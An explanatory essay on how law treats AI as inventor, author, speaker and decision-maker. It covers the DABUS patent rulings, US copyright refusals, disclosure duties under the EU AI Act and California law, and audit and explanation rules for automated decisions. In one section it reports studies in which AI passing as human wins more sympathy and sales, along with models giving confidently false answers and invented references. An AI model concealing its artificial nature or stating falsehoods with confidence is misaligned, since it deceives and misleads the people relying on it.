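In June 2024, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on the container in *DABUS* (2024). The court agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but held that an applicant can and must name a human inventor even if AI found the solution.

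Thaler had offered the court several versions of his application. The court refused to accept DABUS as the inventor or to let him leave the inventor out. It also refused a version that named Thaler as the inventor but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because this cast doubt on his claim to be the inventor. But it accepted a version that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

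Under this ruling, a person can be the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, even if an AI system made the main contribution. The court left open whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person must train it, start the search or choose among the results. The court thought there would always be someone to name, because no system looked for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This reasoning is less reassuring now that a person's only influence may be one sentence typed to an agent.

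German patent officials don't normally check whether the named person is the inventor, so Thaler's application could go forward after he changed a line on a form, though he still had to show that the container deserved a patent. The same change might have helped him in London, where the judges said the outcome "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

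### One standard and two results

On 28 November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued its examiners the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which applies one legal standard to all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

The standard for inventorship is conception, the forming in the mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or research plan isn't enough.

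Suppose a chemist wants a glue that holds under water but lets go in warm vinegar. She asks a colleague, who gives her a complete recipe. He conceived the glue, so he is the inventor, and the company he signed his rights over to can patent it. Now suppose she asks an AI model instead and gets the same recipe. She had only a goal, so she didn't conceive the glue, and the model can't be an inventor because it isn't a person. The glue therefore has no inventor, so the company can't validly patent it.

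The test is formally equal because it asks in both cases whether a person conceived the invention. But in the second case, the AI system is the only candidate that could have passed, and it isn't eligible. The comparison with laboratory equipment obscures this, because a microscope may help a chemist have an idea but, unlike an AI system, can't give her a finished recipe. The guidance accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" but calls them tools of a human inventor, which assumes that a person conceived the invention. It also cites an old case in which Samuel Morse remained the inventor of his telegraph although he had consulted scientists. But if one of those scientists had given him the complete design, that scientist would have been the inventor.

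The chemist might still qualify if she contributed more. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), gives examples from the law firm Nixon Peabody. A researcher who gives a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet set criteria can argue that the model only followed her instructions. A researcher who asks it to search all available cancer data for possible treatments would need to show that she did something creative afterwards, such as selecting or testing the results.

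### The guidance it replaced

The USPTO's previous guidance, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), stated the difference more openly, acknowledging that an AI system may do things that "if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". The office accepted that a machine could pass this human-comparison test and still not be an inventor, because the statute reserves that status for people.

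Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, a person had to have made a significant contribution to the invention, judged by factors that courts apply to joint inventors. Owning or overseeing the AI system wasn't enough (WilmerHale, *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, 2024). The USPTO withdrew this approach in 2025 because joint inventors must all be people, so someone who works alone with an AI system has no joint inventor.

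The change could matter if the chemist chose the main ingredient of the glue and the model suggested the hardener. If a human colleague had suggested the hardener, the two would probably be joint inventors, and neither would have needed to conceive the whole glue. Under the 2024 guidance, her part might have been significant enough to make her an inventor. Under the 2025 guidance, she must have conceived the whole glue, including the hardener, which she hadn't thought of until the model suggested it. She could argue that she formed the complete idea when she read the suggestion, since inventors may use other people's ideas. But if that argument always worked, she could also claim to have invented the recipe that the model supplied in full.

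On a strict reading, then, the newer test is harder to pass. In practice it may be easier, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Examiners must reject an application that names an AI system as an inventor, but they will often have no reason to question one that doesn't.

Courts aren't bound by the guidance, and by mid-November 2026 they had not ruled on its approach, according to 商傳媒. A competitor accused of copying the glue could argue that no human conceived it. Nixon Peabody warns that if even one of a patent's claims (the numbered statements of what it covers) lacks a human inventor, the whole patent might be invalid. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should price this uncertainty as a separate risk. For example, a buyer who would pay $10 million for a secure patent might offer $8 million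 if there were a one-in-five chance of losing it for this reason.

### A picture without an author

Thaler also asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit had to infer the meaning of "author" from the rest of the Copyright Act, which doesn't define it. The court pointed out that copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, that some rights pass to a widow or children, and that joint authors must intend to combine their work. Machines don't die, marry or, in the court's view, intend anything. The court conceded that none of these features is essential. Copyright protected books by married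 women in the nineteenth century, although the law forbade them to own the copyrights. But the court held that the statute as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

Companies complicate this argument because a company has no surviving spouse either, yet it can count as the author of what its employees write. The court replied that under the Act an employer is "considered" the author, so a human first creates the work and the law then moves the right to the company. This is a fair reading, but it also shows that legislators can give the right to someone other than the creator when that is useful. In 1988, Britain's Parliament went further and gave computer-generated works with no human author 50 years of copyright, held by whoever made the arrangements for creating them.

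On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons. Declining a case doesn't endorse the ruling below, although Bomboy (2026) writes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the justices "agreed" with the lower court. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands, and other appeals courts can still disagree with it. They seem unlikely to do so for a work with no human contribution, because one of them had already held that authors must be human and another had strongly implied it.

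The denial leaves open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not change the rule by an ordinary law. The denial also leaves open whether someone can be the author of a picture because they used an AI system to make it. Thaler raised this argument too late.

Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen is contesting the refusal in a Colorado court. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he compares Midjourney to a camera. His case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

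The office compares prompts to the instructions a client gives an artist. A client who sends a painter 600 instructions usually doesn't become the author of the painting, so the comparison counts against Allen. The painter would own the copyright, though, whereas with Midjourney nobody does. Allen's camera comparison also has some force, because a photographer who takes 600 pictures and keeps one owns the copyright in it. But she also chose where to stand and when to press the button, and a court will have to decide whether Allen had similar control over his picture.

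### What applicants have to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office does impose a duty on people who register a copyright. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial, explain what a human contributed, and exclude the AI-generated part from their claim. The duty isn't onerous, because the office says in its later *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* that a simple statement is enough and that it will never require a detailed list of every use of AI.

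An applicant who doesn't disclose AI-generated material may lose the copyright registration, which American authors generally need before they can sue for infringement. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known the truth.

The duty to leave AI-generated material out of a copyright claim resembles one that applies to everyone. A songwriter who sets a Victorian poem to music, for example, has to leave the words out of her claim. In both cases people can use the register to see which parts of a work they may copy, so the duty is easy to justify as long as AI-generated material has no copyright.

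The patent system requires less disclosure. The 2024 guidance included a reminder of applicants' duty of candour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Will the Real Inventor Please Stand Up* (2024). The 2025 guidance doesn't mention that duty, which still applies, or require applicants to disclose whether they used AI.

### Do machines need an incentive?

The usual defence of these rules is that patents and copyrights exist to encourage people to create things, and machines don't respond to economic incentives. The D.C. Circuit used this argument, but Thaler's concern was with the people who build and run AI systems, who do respond to money. The court answered that they can still protect works they create with AI's help, but that doesn't help someone whose model did everything.

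Suppose the company spends $300 on computing to get the glue recipe from the model, and must spend $2 million on testing before anyone can sell the glue. If competitors are free to copy the glue, the company might not pay for the tests. Or it might keep the recipe secret, which Nixon Peabody suggests considering when an invention has no clear human inventor. A patent would have required the company to publish the recipe. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's argument about disclosure speculative, but lawyers now discuss this kind of secrecy with their clients.

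The opposite worry is that a firm with enough computers could generate thousands of inventions with little effort and charge everyone else for 20 years. But people can also come up with valuable inventions with little effort. Patent law could deal with both cases through its existing rule that an invention must not be obvious to someone skilled in the field. If any chemist could get the glue recipe by asking an ordinary model, a court could call the recipe obvious no matter who thought of it. Raising that standard would be better than asking whether a person or a machine had the idea, because it would exclude trivial inventions by people and still allow patents for difficult ones by machines.

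The incentive argument is more persuasive for pictures. A picture needs no laboratory tests, and someone who can make one in a minute will probably do so without copyright. A studio that spends months directing an AI-generated film needs some protection, but it can usually point to human choices in the script and editing.

### A name to hold responsible

Another defence is that somebody should be accountable for an invention or a book. A human inventor can swear that the application is true, explain it in court and be punished for lying. DABUS can do none of these things, so Thaler had to sign on its behalf.

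This is a reason to require a responsible human applicant, but that person needn't be the inventor. Thaler was willing to sign the papers, and he could have been punished for lying in them. The named inventor also doesn't generally pay if the invention hurts someone. If the glue burns a customer's hand, the customer will sue the company that sold it, whoever conceived the recipe.

Reserving copyright for people may also protect human artists from competition from AI, which worries many of them. A toy company that wants to own its mascot for decades has a reason to hire an illustrator, because competitors could put an unprotected AI-generated mascot on their own toys. But a magazine that needs a picture for one article may not care if others copy it later. The rule therefore mainly helps artists whose clients want to own the work.

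The protection is even weaker for inventors. A firm that can't patent its model's inventions can publish them, and patent offices would probably refuse a patent to a human who later had the same idea, because it would no longer be new.

### Does the rule reward concealment?

Abbott's principle of AI legal neutrality would let the owner of DABUS have the patents. He argues that the present rule rewards people for hiding what their machines did. Thaler lost because he told patent offices that he believed DABUS was the inventor. If another owner had named herself as the inventor on the same application, the American office would have presumed that she was. Abbott also says the rule diminishes the achievements of real inventors, since someone who only typed a request gets the same credit as someone who solved the problem.

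Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* makes a related criticism of the copyright ruling, predicting that the human-authorship rule will have little practical effect because an applicant can name whoever used the AI system as the nominal author.

No study seems to have directly measured how often applicants hide their use of AI. The closest evidence comes from Skadden's *Copyright Office Provides Guidance* (2023), which reports that the Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year but by summer 2023 had received fewer than 100 registrations that declared any use of generative AI. If 1% of the applications in a three-month period had contained enough AI-generated material to declare, there would have been about 1,250.

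That comparison is suggestive but weak. The disclosure policy was only a few months old, many of the works predated the popular AI tools, and nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. Some applicants may also have been confused about the rule. The office found some who hadn't declared AI-generated material but had named the AI tool in the title or acknowledgments, which suggests they weren't trying to hide it. There is no similar count for patents.

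Lying carries some risk because a competitor who challenges a patent in court may obtain the inventor's chatbot conversations. But most patents never reach a court, so Abbott is probably right about the incentive, though nobody has measured its effect.

Abbott would name the AI system as inventor and give the patent to its owner. The German ruling is less radical but still removes much of the reason to lie, because applicants can admit that they used AI as long as they also name a person. But that person may have done very little, which is the undeserved credit that Abbott objects to. A patent office could instead let an application state that no human conceived the invention and that the applicant is responsible for it. Nobody would then have to pretend that DABUS has rights or that Thaler designed the container.

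## Disclosure: telling people that a speaker or text is artificial

A patent applicant who discloses that a machine did the inventing tells an official, but newer laws require telling ordinary people when they are chatting with a machine or looking at pictures it made. Suppose a charity pays a student to message past donors through its website. She pastes in lines from a script and tells each donor how much their last gift moved her, and she doesn't have to mention that she does this forty times a day. If an AI agent sends the same messages instead, EU law requires that donors be told it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Similarly, a photographer generally doesn't have to reveal that she staged a scene on a real street, but a newspaper that publishes a realistic AI-generated picture of that street may have to label it.

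### Who has to tell whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four of the six duties below and has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left the substance of Article 50 unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

| Rule | Who must act | What people or software must be able to learn | Main exceptions |
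|---|---|---|---|
| EU, conversations | Developer | That the user is dealing with an AI, by the first interaction | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| EU, generated text, images, audio and video | Developer | That the output is artificial, through a machine-readable mark | Help with standard editing, or little change to the user's material |
| EU, deepfakes | Deployer | That AI made or altered the content | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
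| EU, text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | That AI made or altered the text | A person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| California, bot law | Whoever uses the bot | That it is a bot | No duty without an intent to deceive, and only for sales and votes |
| California, SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | That the chatbot isn't human | Adults it wouldn't mislead; customer service bots, some game characters and voice assistants |

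The machine-readable mark is meant to be detected by software, so that a social network, for example, can show users a label. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Content already circulating before August doesn't need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so a man who makes a deepfake of his brother for a family party doesn't have to label it.

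The EU AI Act lightens the disclosure duty for artistic and satirical works but doesn't remove it. A film-maker must still disclose a deepfake, but may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the film. ANI's *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026) incorrectly describes these works as exempt.

The exception for edited text is more generous. If a local newspaper uses a model to draft a report on a council meeting, and an editor checks the draft and takes responsibility for it, the newspaper doesn't have to tell readers that a model wrote it. Readers still have someone to blame for mistakes, which suggests that the EU's priority here is accountability more than authorship. But how broad the exception is depends on what counts as checking, and an editor who approves 200 articles in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each.

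California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower than Article 50. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online only when the user intends to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so sell something or influence a vote. The charity isn't selling anything, so its agent probably wouldn't have to disclose that it is artificial. The law also defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person (Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019), so a political campaign could try to avoid the duty by having a volunteer write a third of the posts. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB410*, 2025).

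SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. The operator must give notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, even if nobody intended to deceive. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, repeat this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, and suggest a break each time. Users who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version would have required reminders every three hours for adults too, and an analysis for the California Legislature records that the bill lost some support when legislators removed that requirement.

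The reminder is a weak protection for a teenager who already knows the companion is software. The boy in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had a notice above his chats saying everything the characters said was made up. SB 243 is better where it goes beyond disclosure, for example by requiring operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. In September 2026 California enacted further limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

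### Why a machine should say what it is

Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gives the purpose as "helping citizens know when they are interacting with AI" in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). That can't justify the rule by itself, because it assumes that machines are special without giving a reason why people would want to know.

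When the student writes that a gift moved her, the donor will probably infer that she means it and that a person spent a few minutes on him, which suggests that the charity values his support. He may also assume that she has something to lose by lying, since she could be embarrassed or sacked. The script makes it doubtful that she means it, but the other two inferences are still correct. If an AI agent sends the message, all three are unsafe, because it may feel nothing, its time costs almost nothing, and it has no job or reputation of its own.

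The donor can't easily detect the difference. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. Models have improved a great deal since then.

People also seem to care who is speaking, even when the words are the same. In nine studies by Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply written by an AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than the others did. An AI that poses as a person can therefore get a more favourable response than it would if people knew it was an AI.

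Hiding that a speaker is artificial can also bring in money. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers weren't told what it was, but its sales fell by about 80% when this was disclosed at the start. Buyers normally consider who is making an offer, and a seller shouldn't get to decide that this is irrelevant, even if some customers missed a good deal. A critic of disclosure could call their reaction prejudice, since the offer was the same. The chatbots were primitive, so the drop may be smaller now that people are used to better ones.

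The law could require everyone, not just users of AI, to disclose when they spent no time on a message or don't mean what it says. The first rule would cover every mass-mailed letter, and the second would be impossible to enforce. The use of a machine is a better proxy for both, because a charity, for example, knows whether it is using an AI agent and can say so in one sentence. The difficult cases are mixed ones, such as a student who lets a model write each message and clicks "send" after a glance.

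This argument is much weaker for pictures. Viewers of a news photograph mostly want to know whether the event happened. Knowing whether AI was used doesn't tell them, because an actor can stage an arrest without it and an editor may use it to remove dust from a genuine photograph. Lawmakers can instead require disclosure of the specific property that matters to viewers. Since 2017 France has required labels on commercial photographs of models whose figures have been made slimmer or thicker with editing software, even if a person did the retouching by hand. People also have to disclose some hidden facts about what they say, such as when an influencer has been paid to praise a face cream.

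### What labels do to belief

Disclosure could be worthwhile even if it changed nobody's opinion, because people may want to know whom they are talking to. But lawmakers also hope that labels will protect people from deception, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, judged accuracy or willingness to share. Being equally persuaded whatever the label is reasonable if the message contained good arguments, since an argument doesn't get worse when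 a machine makes it. But the result also suggests that labels may not make AI propaganda less persuasive.

Belief in a headline depends more on trust in its source. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had produced the whole article without supervision, so a newspaper that labels a small amount of AI help could lose trust it deserves.

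*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying result for Article 50. In an experiment, more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU judged claims shown with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on the AI images reduced the credibility of false claims, as intended, but also of true ones. Participants also found false claims with human-made images more credible when labels were in use than without them, so labeling AI images helps people who mislead others with real photographs.

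Labels can mislead a sensible viewer. Suppose 1,000 political videos are circulating, of which 800 are honest recordings, 150 are harmless AI-generated videos and 50 are AI-generated fakes. The law requires labels on AI-generated videos, and the honest creators label their 150 while the fakers ignore it. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated falls from 20% to about 6% (50 in 850), but the chance that it is a fake rises slightly, from 5% to about 6%. A viewer who takes a missing label as a sign of honesty is therefore mistaken, though the labels do help someone who only wants to avoid AI.

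A visible warning doesn't always work, even when it is accurate and the viewer believes it. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), about 670 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first received a warning that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they had believed the warning. So labeling a fake video that could ruin someone's reputation isn't enough, and the victim also needs a way to get it removed.

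Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that Article 50 can help with transparency and accountability but can't by itself deal with the broader threats to European democracies. That seems about right. Labels tell people how something was made, but the experiments suggest that people often read them as judgments of whether it is true.

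### California's election deepfake laws

A US legislature that wants to go further must also deal with the First Amendment. In 2024, California passed two laws on election deepfakes: AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms, and AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed the content. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and others challenged both laws. The same judge ruled against both in August 2025, on different grounds.

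California's AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove or label certain deceptive election content and to respond to users' reports within 36 hours, according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). The US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2655 in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) because the law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The court therefore didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. California appealed, and X Corp. filed its brief in March 2026.

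The free-speech ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), concerned AB 2839. That law prohibited certain digitally created or altered election content if it would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely, for instance, to harm a candidate's chances. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It applied to fakes that hurt a candidate but not to those that helped one, and it let almost anyone who received the content sue. The judge also found the law too vague, because nobody can say in advance what will harm a candidate. California's own lawyer wouldn't say whether the Harris video broke the law.

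California's AB 2839 let satirists escape liability by adding a disclaimer, but the required size meant it would often have filled the whole screen. The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The EU's lighter duty for satire avoids part of this problem, but an American court might still object to requiring satirists to disclose anything. The order protects only the people who sued from enforcement of AB 2839, though others could use the same arguments.

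A law that restricts too much speech is unconstitutional even if it treats people and machines alike. California's AB 2839 covered digital alterations in general, including those a person makes by hand, so it didn't single out AI. A ban on election deception by any means would restrict even more political speech, and the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. The US Supreme Court held this in 2012, in the case of a man who had falsely claimed to hold a military medal.

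A narrower rule would have a better chance in court, and it wouldn't need to mention machines. The judge suggested limiting the law to false speech that actually interferes with voting or causes intimidation, or to demonstrably false statements about things like when and where to vote. A law against giving voters the wrong polling date would apply equally to a cloned voice, a human impressionist and a printed leaflet. The narrower rule would leave many damaging fakes of candidates to defamation law, which is slow, so a victim might win only after the election.

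A law requiring commercial chatbots to disclose that they are artificial is easier to defend in US courts than one requiring a banner across a political joke. Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about its product, as long as the burden isn't excessive, and a short notice on a companion chatbot fits that description much better.

### Should machines have to be more truthful than people?

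A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still give a wrong answer, so some scholars would regulate what it says. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell this. Under this proposal, institutions would test systems before release and judge complaints about them afterwards.

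This is stricter than the law for people, who may say many false things as long as they don't defame, defraud or commit perjury. Evans and colleagues argue that the differences between AI systems and people make higher and more precise standards possible. For example, a standard that applies to statements avoids having to establish an AI system's intent. Strict rules are also less intrusive for machines, which have no private lives, whereas people would hate a law that punished them for praising a friend's bad cooking. As with hiring software, an examiner can test a model thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

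Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned with "careless speech" than with lies. They use the term for confident, plausible answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do little harm, but they think that together such answers could gradually degrade what a society knows. They found that EU law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, in particular sectors, and they propose a general duty for developers of language models.

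It is hard to settle who should decide what is true. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a fact that Covid-19 was not airborne. A regulator that relied on that announcement would have penalised a model for giving the better answer. Evans and colleagues recognise a worse danger, that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. A government could then change what hundreds of millions of people hear by pressuring a few developers, which is much easier than silencing that many people. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to bring models closer to the truth, which would make abuse easier to see. But a majority can be wrong too, and people shouldn't settle most disputed questions of fact by voting.

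A narrower duty would avoid most of this. An examiner can check whether a source exists and supports the sentence that cites it without deciding who is right about the subject. She can also test a model for overconfidence on questions with uncontroversial answers. If it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and only 600 are correct, she can call it overconfident without taking a political side. American developers would probably still object that such a duty regulates their speech, as they already do when people sue over a chatbot's output. But the narrower duty is easier to defend than a general duty to be right, and it deals with much of what Wachter and colleagues call careless speech.

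Such a duty could apply to people as well as machines. Lawyers already risk penalties for citing invented cases in court, whether they made the cases up or copied them from a chatbot. A publisher that sold a medical handbook full of invented references would deserve no more leniency than a developer whose model produced such references.

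## Automated decisions: duties to explain, audit and provide a human

It is hard to check why a bank turned someone down for a loan. If a nurse is refused a loan and a job at a private clinic, what she can demand next often depends on whether a person or a program made each decision.

| Refusal | If a person decided | If software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, United States | The specific main reasons | The same |
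| Loan, EU | A copy of her data, and the result of any database check behind the refusal | Also an explanation and a human review |
| Job, EU | A copy of her data, but generally no reasons | Also an explanation and a human review |
| Job, New York City | Nothing as a rule | Advance notice, and a public audit of the tool |
| Job, Colorado, from January 2027 | Nothing as a rule | Notice, an account of the software's role, correction of her data and, within limits, a human review |

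In every case, she can sue for unlawful discrimination if she can find evidence of it. The American rule on loans is unusual because it is the same in both columns. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give her the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Federal regulations don't accept "you failed to reach the required score" as a reason. The rule helps people correct mistakes and notice discrimination, both of which can come from a bank manager or a program.

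### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let her have a human intervene, express her view and contest the decision. Another article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

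These duties don't apply if a human really made the decision, so a bank could try to avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in December 2023, in a case where a German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculated scores, because it considered the details a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law wouldn't have required SCHUFA to explain the score, even though it could, and the bank would have been unable to explain it.

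The ruling leaves national courts to decide how strongly a bank must rely on a score for it to apply. The ruling is easy to apply to a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but harder to apply to one that also considers income and an interview.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides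 how much she may see.

Suppose the nurse needed 620 points for her loan and got 605, and that an unpaid phone bill had lowered her score by 20. Being told in a letter that she would have qualified without the unpaid bill is more useful to her than seeing the formula, especially if the bill was her former flatmate's.

A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, drops the word "solely". Borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. This is a better rule for loans because a bank can't avoid it by adding a clerk to the process.

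In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The change would list the cases in which firms may fully automate a decision, and make clear that a contract can justify this even if a human could have decided instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states appears to have removed the change. Since the proposal needs their agreement as well as the European Parliament's, the original wording may well survive.

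### New York City audits the tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law doesn't require employers to tell candidates why they were rejected.

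The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the clinic's software selects 300 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,500 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so the clinic could publish its 0.75 and keep using the software.

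The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good nurses, so software that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

Another weakness is that an audit may pool data from several employers. Suppose one hospital's settings select 50% of men and 25% of women, while another's do the reverse. If both screen the same numbers of men and women, the pooled rate is 37.5% for each sex. The pooled ratio is therefore 1, although each hospital's ratio is 0.5.

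Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is a serious fault in a law that relies on publicity.

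The city's enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. That is not surprising, since applicants are unlikely to know that an audit is missing, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

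### Colorado starts again

Colorado tried to regulate the quality of automated decisions directly. Its 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, according to Byte Back (2026). They had to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intentional. Employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) explains. The governor who signed the act had doubts about it, and in May 2025 he joined other officials in asking legislators to delay it.

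Elon Musk's company xAI sued to halt the act in April 2026, before it took effect. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was trying to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

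The objection to the exemption is serious. But the objection to preventing unintentional disparities isn't really about AI. Federal employment law already lets applicants challenge a hiring test, even one marked by a person, if it disproportionately excludes one group without a good business reason. If a state can't ask developers to avoid such disparities, it is hard to see why it can ask employers to. The free-speech argument seems weakest for the software that rejected the nurse, because a job applicant's score doesn't express much of a political view.

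Colorado's legislature replaced the act with *Senate Bill 26-189* before a court could rule on any of this. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and drops the general duty of care. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, so a clinic can't avoid the law by having a manager approve the software's ranking.

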